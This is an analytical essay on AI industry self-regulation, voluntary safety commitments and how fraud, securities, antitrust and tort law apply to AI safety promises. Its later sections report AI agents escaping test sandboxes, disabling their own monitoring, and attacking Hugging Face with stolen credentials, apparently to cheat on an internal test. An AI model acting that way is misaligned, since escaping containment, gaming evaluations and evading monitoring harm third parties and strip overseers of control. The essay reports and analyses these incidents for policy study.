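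Another attempt followed in Paris on 9 November 2026, when ten companies and six countries signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The United States and China did not sign. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of problems and shut systems down when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the text still contains no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak.

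The signatories vary by text. The table includes the White House Accord of September 2026, President Trump's agreement with the industry.

| | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | White House Accord 2026 | Paris Call 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
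| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The newest framework is the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III launched at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026 in front of executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies. One principle is that developers and the businesses that use their models should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that the principles aren't meant to shape future regulation.

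### Did companies keep their word?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments of 2023 into specific criteria and scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 52 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Their average score for this was 17 per cent, and eleven scored zero. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its maker's safeguards.

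These scores measure disclosure better than conduct. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero, though it might have good reasons to keep the details from thieves. Some of the sixteen, such as Adobe, also don't develop the kind of model that the commitments were mainly about. But outsiders have little reason to trust a promise they can't check, so the low scores reflect a weakness even if some companies did better in private.

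In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve of the frameworks that companies published after Seoul. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and responds to risks, and who inside the company is responsible. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Hardly any company had put a number on the risk it would accept or said clearly what result would make it stop development.

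SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 52 per cent if it copied the best existing practice on each criterion. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by doing only what some rival already does, and an industry body would ideally encourage this. Even so, the resulting framework would miss almost half the marks.

The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, since nobody knows how to estimate the chance of an AI disaster as precisely as engineers can estimate the chance that a valve will fail. SaferAI's ratings, like the FTC's surveys of privacy policies, are also based on written promises, so a company with careful engineers could score poorly because its framework is vague.

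Outsiders can see some of what companies do. For example, the Seoul signatories promised to publish frameworks by February 2025, but Elon Musk's company xAI had published only a draft by then and did not finish it until August.

Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in September 2026 that models had got out of test environments. Some had reached live systems, and OpenAI's agents had entered government websites in Australia and the United States. On 20 September an automatic kill switch failed, and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. All four companies had published safety frameworks by then. The frameworks may have prevented worse incidents, but they didn't ensure that the companies could contain their models during tests.

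At the end of that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model because of safety concerns. This is some of the best evidence for self-regulation in AI, because the company gave up revenue when no authority had ordered it to. But OpenAI was under intense public pressure at the time, so we can't infer what it would do without public scrutiny.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

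In its 2023 framework, Anthropic made an unusually strong promise to stop training its models if they became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors did. It dropped this promise in February 2026.

Anthropic gave several reasons. It often could not tell from tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Some of the safeguards it had planned for very capable models, such as security against theft by governments, were probably impossible for any company to achieve alone. Governments had not passed the laws that Anthropic had hoped its example would encourage. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace, which could make the world less safe.

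Whether a pause by one careful company would make the world more dangerous depends on how its competitors would react. Suppose three companies each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a fourth, more careful company has a 0.4 per cent chance. If the careful company pauses, the total risk falls from about 3.4 per cent to 3 per cent. The pause increases the total only if it raises each competitor's risk by more than about 0.13 percentage points. That could happen if the competitors relied on the careful company's safety research, or if they took on its customers and used the money to move faster. Nobody has measured this effect, and Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in believing in it.

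The new policy replaced the promise with a public list of safety goals, regular reports on risk, and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic said it would still delay development, mainly if it was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Critics read the change as proof that companies keep voluntary promises only until doing so becomes expensive. In November 2026 more than 1,000 people signed a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision as one of their reasons. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw the decision mainly as a sign that methods for measuring and reducing danger were falling behind the models.

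Both readings fit the theory of free-riding, since most of the benefit of a pause would go to other people. The company's explanation is therefore a fairly good argument for rules that bind every developer at once, and Anthropic has asked for such rules.

### An outsider checks a company's own report

Outsiders can at least examine Anthropic's risk reports. In one of them, Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers didn't intend) was low. METR published a review of this conclusion on 20 October.

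METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But it thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in risk. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

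The review is evidence for voluntary oversight but also shows its limits. Anthropic gave a critic confidential material and let it publish an unflattering verdict, which the New York Stock Exchange of the 1930s would have been very unlikely to do. In September the company had promised outside evaluators the same kind of permanent access its own employees have, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). But METR couldn't order Anthropic to fix anything, and no other company had to accept a similar review.

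### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred name for AI. Several of these companies had just disclosed that their models had broken into other people's systems, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains. The main text fills a single page and commits each company to four layers of control:

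1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models during training and use for dangers such as cyber attacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also makes sure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** Its members check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** This outsider makes an independent assessment of the same controls.
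4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from everyone else and make sure that the company acts on them.

Large companies already use this arrangement to check their accounts. It addresses the problem that managers who want to release a product quickly are poor judges of whether it is ready.

The Accord omits most of the features that make financial audits effective. The National Law Review points out that it is not legally binding, imposes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. The Accord also doesn't name the auditors, set qualifications for them or specify what they must test. Companies don't have to publish the results, and their directors don't have to take any specific action when an auditor finds a serious danger.

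Avani Desai, who runs an auditing firm, describes a hypothetical case in which an AI company hires an evaluator that helped design the controls it is assessing (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). They agree on a narrow set of questions, and the evaluator issues a favourable report, which customers may take as approval of the whole system. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would profit from stricter standards, but similar conflicts of interest contributed to the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, after which Congress banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audited.

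Trump argued for the Accord mainly on grounds of growth and competition. He said he would "never stifle the growth" of a technology he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution, and that the race with China has no second place. WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that he called the agreement "morally binding" and planned to appoint a committee of about ten people to oversee it. "They understand that they have to self-police," he told reporters. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

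A better argument for the voluntary approach than the president's is that companies understand their models far better than officials do, and a detailed technical rule could be out of date within months. A duty to have working controls and let an outsider test them would last longer. The signatories can also start at once, while Congress might take years, and lawmakers could later turn the parts that work into law. The text, as printed in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, allows for this: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

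This argument has some historical support, since Congress based the law on stockbrokers partly on rules the brokers had already written. But it did so only after those rules had failed badly. The companies were also already taking, or had already promised, some of the Accord's steps.

Officials and the six companies met on 3 December to set dates, which CNA (2026) reports:

- **By 31 December 2026,** each company will form its internal team and hire an external auditor. It will also announce how it plans to introduce its internal controls.
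- **By 31 January 2027,** each company will have minimum standards for those controls. Its board committee will "aim" to hold a first meeting on compliance.

These dates make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its promises, which was hard with the 2023 commitments. But each company will write its own minimum standards, and the companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to settle those standards. An auditor could truthfully report that a company met its standards even if they were poor. Responsible Care's outside audits had the same weakness.

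### A standards body without a supervisor

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the three companies hoped to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

The three companies had first wanted a public-private body. According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of that report, the White House drafted an executive order to create one. The draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected. White House officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government took any further part.

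The Authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting accidents, and define what companies must do to keep the vague promises they have made. It would also certify auditors, which could fill one of the gaps in the Accord. Its planners haven't decided whether it should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some of this work, but members of the planning group doubt that it has enough money and staff.

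Google, OpenAI and Anthropic modeled their planned Standards Authority on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, but membership would be voluntary and no public body would supervise it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has yet said what enforcement powers it would have. For now it looks more like the accountants' old peer review scheme than FINRA.

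The best precedent for the Authority is INPO, the nuclear industry's private inspectorate. AI, like nuclear power, involves only a handful of companies, so each would bear a fairly large share of the damage from a disaster. Each also has the expertise to spot the others' mistakes. An industry body could pay higher salaries than a government laboratory can.

The comparison fails in other ways. AI companies compete much harder than nuclear utilities did, releasing better models every few months. A company could also leave the Authority without losing its insurance. No public agency would oversee the Authority, so DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty's model suggests that it would investigate its members too little.

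Opponents object for different reasons. Zuckerberg thinks each company should answer for its own products and already has good reason to move at a safe pace. Greenspan made a similar argument in 1963. Smaller companies fear a club of incumbents. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez said that AI does need guardrails and that the dispute is over who writes them.

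The plan gives some grounds for this fear. The Authority would decide which models need assessment, and 李 reports that some people in the industry expect open-source developers, who let anyone download their models, to have little say in its rules. But the first round of assessments would not cover Meta or most open-source developers. This limits the burden on smaller competitors but leaves some capable models unassessed.

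### Proposals with a public authority

The Authority grew out of a stronger proposal by Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, who called in July 2026 for a US standards body modelled on FINRA. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains how it would work. A company would submit a frontier model up to 30 days before release, and experts would test whether it could help with cyber attacks or biological weapons and whether it deceived its users. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but once the process had been shown to work, no company could release a frontier model in the United States without going through it.

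This plan is probably the best compromise between expertise and compulsion. Companies would supply most of the money and technical knowledge, and a public agency would supervise. The 30-day delay is short compared with the years a new medicine needs. The voluntary stage would let the testers learn from their mistakes before anyone's business depended on the results.

The Council's three authors see several unsolved problems. A body that depends on the industry's money may go easy on it, as credit-rating agencies did before 2008 when they took fees from the issuers whose securities they rated. Its findings might be useful to an enemy, which would make it a target for foreign spies. Scientists also haven't agreed on how to measure the dangers. They recommend using only money from outside the industry to write the standards, and having companies pay for shared testing equipment. This would remove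 part of the conflict of interest, but someone would have to provide the outside funding.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which approves aircraft designs before they carry passengers and can ground a plane later found to be unsafe. The case for such an agency is strongest where a company doesn't know about a danger, because a required test could reveal it before anyone was hurt. The agency would also bind Anthropic's competitors, which would remove Anthropic's main reason for refusing to pause alone.

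The FAA lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work, partly because they know the planes best. It approved Boeing's 737 MAX without fully understanding a new flight-control system, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An AI agency would depend on companies' knowledge at least as much. Officials would also have to decide what counts as safe before the science is settled, and a mistake could keep a useful model off the market or shut out a small developer that couldn't afford the process.

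The FRONTIER Act takes a third approach by relying on licensed verifiers. The law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had described the general idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In this model, a government sets the results it wants, such as an acceptable level of risk, and licenses private organisations to achieve them. Each company must choose one and follow its rules. The bill has already been redrafted, so its details may change again.

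Supporters expect verifiers to compete to find cheaper and better ways to check models, which a single agency has little reason to look for. But because companies choose their own verifiers, the verifiers may compete by being lenient, a problem that affected both TRUSTe's privacy seals and corporate auditing. The government can discourage leniency by revoking licences, but it would still need its own experts to recognise bad verifiers, though fewer than an agency that tested every model.

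The main proposals thus differ more over who has the last word than over who does the testing:

| | Must companies take part? | Who does the checking? | Who can overrule the checkers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | An auditor the company hires | Nobody |
| Standards Authority | No | Undecided | Nobody |
| Hassabis's body | Eventually | Experts funded mostly by industry | A public supervisor |
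| FAA-style agency | Yes | The agency, with companies' help | The courts |
| Regulatory markets | Yes | Licensed private verifiers | The government that licenses them |

Stigler's theory of capture explains only part of this dispute. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic lead the market and have asked for standards that could burden newcomers. But Meta and Nvidia are also very large incumbents, and they helped stop the federal version.

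### When competitors agree to slow down

Any plan for companies to act together must also comply with competition law, which bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow its own research whenever it likes, but if four companies agree to do so, customers may get worse products or pay more for them.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported it. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that now includes xAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement.

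The subscribers will have to show that an agreement existed. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough, because each may have made the same decision independently. Public support for an essay seems weak evidence of an agreement, especially if the companies kept releasing models. But a signed promise to delay training would be much riskier for them, even if everyone who signed it was sincerely worried about safety.

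The Supreme Court has already rejected a safety defence of this kind. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court replied that competition law doesn't let an industry decide that competition itself is bad for the public, and that only Congress can make that exception.

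Standards are easier to defend than a slowdown, because companies can agree on how to test a model and still compete to build one. But members must not use the standards to keep rivals out. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members to vote down plastic conduit. The Supreme Court held that competition law applied to them. Gomez's complaint about a cartel would be much more serious if the Standards Authority used its standards to shut out open models.

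A public supervisor would give companies some protection from antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court ruled that brokers could not be liable under that law for their fixed commissions, because Congress had put those rates under the SEC's control. The Standards Authority would have no such supervisor, so its founders would avoid official interference but take on more legal risk whenever they tried to discipline a member or exclude a competitor.

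Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies can coordinate on safety. Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Fladgate reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules, and warned that this could look like "moat digging". Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance could, for example, let companies warn each other about a dangerous flaw but still forbid them to agree on when to release their next models.

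## Fraud and consumer law applied to AI safety promises

Fraud and consumer law govern what AI companies tell people outside the industry, even when breaking a promise carries no penalty of its own, as with the White House Accord. American authorities have often used these laws against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it had exaggerated how safely it develops AI.

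### Claims that an investigator can check

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled for $193,000 and agreed not to make such claims without evidence. The FTC treats a factual claim about a product as an implied statement that the seller has good grounds for it. So if Northlight had never tested its battery in the cold, the FTC would consider it deceptive to call the battery safe at any temperature, even if the claim turned out to be true.

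Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate, but the FTC alleged that it was 53 per cent accurate on ordinary writing. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which sold software that would supposedly replace human sales staff. The agency alleged that the company had lied about refunds and how much buyers would earn, and that some customers had lost as much as $250,000.

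The FTC has been less willing to act when the AI company itself did not lie. In 2024 it imposed an order on Rytr, whose writing tool could produce detailed but invented customer reviews. A year later, under new leadership, it cancelled the order, calling it an unjustified burden on AI innovation.

Securities regulators and prosecutors have brought similar cases over claims to investors. The investment adviser Delphia told clients that it used AI to analyse their data and choose investments, but it did not. In 2024 it and another adviser, Global Predictions, paid the SEC a combined $400,000. In 2025 prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, who had raised more than $40 million for a shopping app by saying that AI completed the purchases. Prosecutors alleged that workers in the Philippines had completed them by hand.

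In all of these cases an investigator could compare a claim about the present with the facts. Safety promises are often about the future, and they use words such as "robust" that are hard to prove false. They also describe work that outsiders can't see, but so do privacy policies, which the FTC has enforced for more than twenty years.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The tests ran in a sandbox, a computing environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. According to Fortune (2026), they were apparently looking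 for information to help them cheat on one of OpenAI's internal tests.

California alleges in its complaint that about 1,200 OpenAI agents used a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack that lasted two and a half days and involved roughly 17,600 actions (Headwaters Wire, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026).

According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised better-isolated test environments and stronger controls on its agents. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important.

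### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave customers and the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to hold them. According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents were escaping. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

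The state makes two legal claims. One is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The other is public nuisance, a very old legal claim against conduct that harms or endangers a whole community, such as polluting a river. Together they give the state four ways to argue its case, and only one depends on a false statement:

| Argument | Does it need a misleading statement? | What the state must show |
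|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent practice | Yes | The public was likely to be misled |
| Unlawful practice | No | OpenAI broke some other law |
| Unfair practice | No | Roughly, the harm outweighed the benefits |
| Public nuisance | No | Unreasonable interference with the rights of a community |

The state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone relied on its statements or lost money, so the word "fraudulent" is misleading here. The law is closer to the FTC's ban on deception than to ordinary fraud in this respect. Much will depend on OpenAI's exact words. A court could dismiss "robust monitoring" as vague praise, but a statement that OpenAI constantly watched its experiments is either true or false. Headwaters Wire reports that the state also relies on OpenAI's safety framework, which called for continuous monitoring. OpenAI could answer that a framework describes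 a company's intentions, and that failing to carry them out isn't deception. That defence is weaker if OpenAI knew about the gap and kept telling people the monitoring existed.

If OpenAI had never said anything about its testing, the state would lose the first argument but keep the other three. Similarly, if Northlight were testing batteries in a shed and one of them burned down the house next door, the neighbour would have a complaint whether or not Northlight had said anything about its testing.

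Each of these three arguments has a difficulty. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of allowing agents to enter other people's systems without permission. California's main computer-crime law punishes people who do this knowingly. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so it is unclear whether the break-in would count as a knowing act by the company. The unfairness and nuisance arguments avoid that question, but a judge would have to weigh the dangers of OpenAI's research against its value, a kind of decision legislatures usually give to a specialised agency.

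Courts disagree about how far nuisance law should extend. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order making paint companies pay to remove lead paint from homes, because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was poisonous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson, saying that nuisance law was not meant to regulate products. California's case against OpenAI is more direct than either, because OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack while OpenAI was running them.

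### Eighty incidents at $2,500 each

California wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants an injunction that, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), would force the company to monitor its models and test them securely. If the state wins the injunction, the judge will in effect write safety rules for OpenAI that its competitors won't have to follow.

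The state also asks for a penalty of $2,500 against each of the two defendants for each violation. The total depends almost entirely on what a court counts as a violation:

| If the court counts | Number | Total for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI admitted | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each action in the attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
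| Each customer misled, if there were a million | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

The last row is hypothetical, but California courts have used similar methods. In a case about surgical mesh, they counted each misleading brochure and similar communication that Johnson & Johnson had sent out, and the company had to pay about $302 million. OpenAI may therefore have to pay much more under the argument that depends on a false statement than under the arguments about the attack itself. In Becker's terms, this could deter misleading promises more than careless testing.

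OpenAI itself told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state also built much of its case on the company's public disclosures, including an October report that agents inside OpenAI could switch off their own monitoring. A company that looked less hard for such incidents, or published less about them, would have given the state less evidence.

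California could still demand documents, but the process has been slow. Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. According to the complaint, as quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI has produced only a "smattering" of public information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

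### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told NPR that California seemed to be picking on one company for a problem that all the leading AI developers have found. He also told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards, and worked constructively with the attorney general.

He has a point about the other companies. NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta have both found that their own systems broke into places they shouldn't have. In September Bonta said his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. But other companies' failures don't answer the deception claim, because they don't make OpenAI's statements about its own testing any more accurate. They are a better answer to the claim that OpenAI's testing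 was unfair, since a court might hesitate to condemn what the whole industry does.

OpenAI also has obligations to California that most companies don't. Attorney General Rob Bonta had to approve its conversion into a more conventional company in 2025. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the approval came with a binding agreement on security, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model. A promise made to the state in exchange for approval is easier to enforce than one made to the public, but few AI companies will ever need an attorney general's permission to restructure.

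### Other lawsuits

When Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, at least eight other states had already sued the company over ChatGPT's effects on its users, particularly children. Florida's lawsuit is more than 80 pages long and names Sam Altman, the chief executive, personally. The claims of deceptive practices and fraudulent misrepresentation depend on false statements, while those of negligence, strict liability and public nuisance do not. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

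Irreplaceable Education Fund and other non-profit organisations have gone furthest in arguing that a company can break the law without lying. On 12 November they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the same Californian law that Bonta used. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' leaders on the dangers of AI and responds, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They argue that a company must stop if it expects its product might cause a catastrophe and has no reliable way to control it.

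If such a suit succeeded, it would cover dangers that fraud law doesn't reach. But private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, which the attorney general doesn't have to do. In 2023 California's Supreme Court ruled that an organisation can meet this requirement by showing that it had to divert staff time to deal with the practice it is challenging. The plaintiffs would still have to persuade a judge to halt much of an industry under a law that doesn't mention AI. They also rely on the companies' own warnings, so a win would discourage executives from voicing their fears.

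### What investors can sue over

Securities law, which protects people who buy shares, is sometimes more lenient about omissions than consumer law. Under the 2024 decision in *Macquarie*, investors can use the main anti-fraud rule to sue over an omission only if it made one of the company's statements misleading.

Suppose a listed AI company's agents have escaped from its sandbox several times. Investors have no claim under that rule if the company tells them nothing about its testing, but it has probably told a half-truth if it says that it tests agents in isolated environments. It also cannot safely warn that agents "could" escape. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to sue Google's parent company for describing security problems as a future risk when it had allegedly already discovered one.

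Two other rules protect companies. Courts ignore vague optimism, which lawyers call puffery, such as the typical "We take safety seriously", because no sensible investor relies on it. And under a 1995 law, investors usually can't sue over a wrong forecast if the company gave meaningful warnings with it, or if they can't prove the company knew it was false. This law gives a good deal of protection to a company that predicts its safeguards will keep up with its models.

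Specific statements about safety can still cost a company money. After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the company assured the public that the plane was safe, although an internal review had found a continuing safety problem with its flight-control system. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle the SEC's charge that it had misled investors.

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 put it under stricter rules than those in *Macquarie*. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company selling new shares to the public is liable if its registration statement is false or omits a required fact, even if nobody meant to deceive investors. The 1995 law's protection for forecasts also doesn't cover initial public offerings, although judges may still excuse a forecast made with clear warnings.

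If the registration statement had included an opinion such as "we believe that the risk of catastrophe from our current models is low", it could have misled investors even if the company sincerely believed it. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion can be misleading, for instance if the company leaves out how little it did to check. METR's review of Anthropic's July risk report agreed that the risk was low but found the evidence for that conclusion inadequate. Investors would look for this kind of gap between a company's stated opinion and its evidence.

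The easiest way to avoid this liability is to describe the danger in full. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs cite a warning in Anthropic's filing of 10 November that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. An investor who had read that warning would struggle to claim ignorance of the risk. But disclosure does not help bystanders, and if the warning is right, Anthropic couldn't pay for all the harm either, which makes it judgment-proof in Shavell's sense.

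Investors can also recover only money they have lost. If a company hides a danger and its share price stays high, investors lose no money and have no reason to sue.

Shareholders have one claim that doesn't depend on a false statement. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most central to the business. In 2019 its Supreme Court let a lawsuit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for overseeing food safety. The board committees that the White House Accord calls for would help directors defend against such a lawsuit, but would also leave records showing what the directors knew.

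### When a voluntary standard becomes evidence

Someone injured by an AI system can sue for negligence without proving that the company lied. The *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* warned companies that tort law applies to them, particularly if they use AI carelessly. The plaintiff has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and courts often consider what other companies do. On this view, voluntary standards gradually acquire legal force. If most leading developers monitor their agents around the clock, one that doesn't will struggle to convince a jury that it was careful.

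An industry can't escape liability just by keeping its standards low. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio weather forecast would have warned their crews about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The case is the usual reply to a defence like Pusateri's, that every major laboratory has the same problem.

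A company's own safety framework can also be evidence against it. Courts often let juries see a defendant's internal rules, but generally don't treat breaking them as proof of negligence, partly because that would punish companies for setting high standards. Lawyers may still advise a company to promise only what it is sure to do, much as they did with privacy policies.

Specific facts about what a company did are more useful to plaintiffs than its assurances. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), about a ChatGPT user whose mental state was deteriorating, quotes Altman's reply to a departing safety researcher, "we have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it", which is too vague to prove false. The complaint's allegation that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into one week could support a negligence claim regardless of what Altman said.

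Negligence law still leaves many victims without compensation. In 2019 California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a huge gas leak couldn't recover lost income from the gas company, because the leak hadn't injured them or damaged their property. If an AI agent shut down a city's payment system for a week, many shops might be in the same position.

### A law about the promises themselves

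SB 53, the California law on frontier models, took effect in January 2026 and closes several of these gaps. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must:

- publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally
- follow that framework
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury
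- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they are following the framework

Each violation of these duties carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can enforce them. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which matters because Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees were among the people most likely to expose corporate fraud.

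A company covered by SB 53 can no longer avoid liability by promising nothing, and the state doesn't have to prove that a broken promise misled customers. But a company that publishes a weak framework and follows it has complied, and a false statement is excused if the company made it in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it.

The first public accusation under SB 53 shows that compliance can depend heavily on how a framework is worded. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI read the requirement as covering only models that could also work on their own for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. It told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance".

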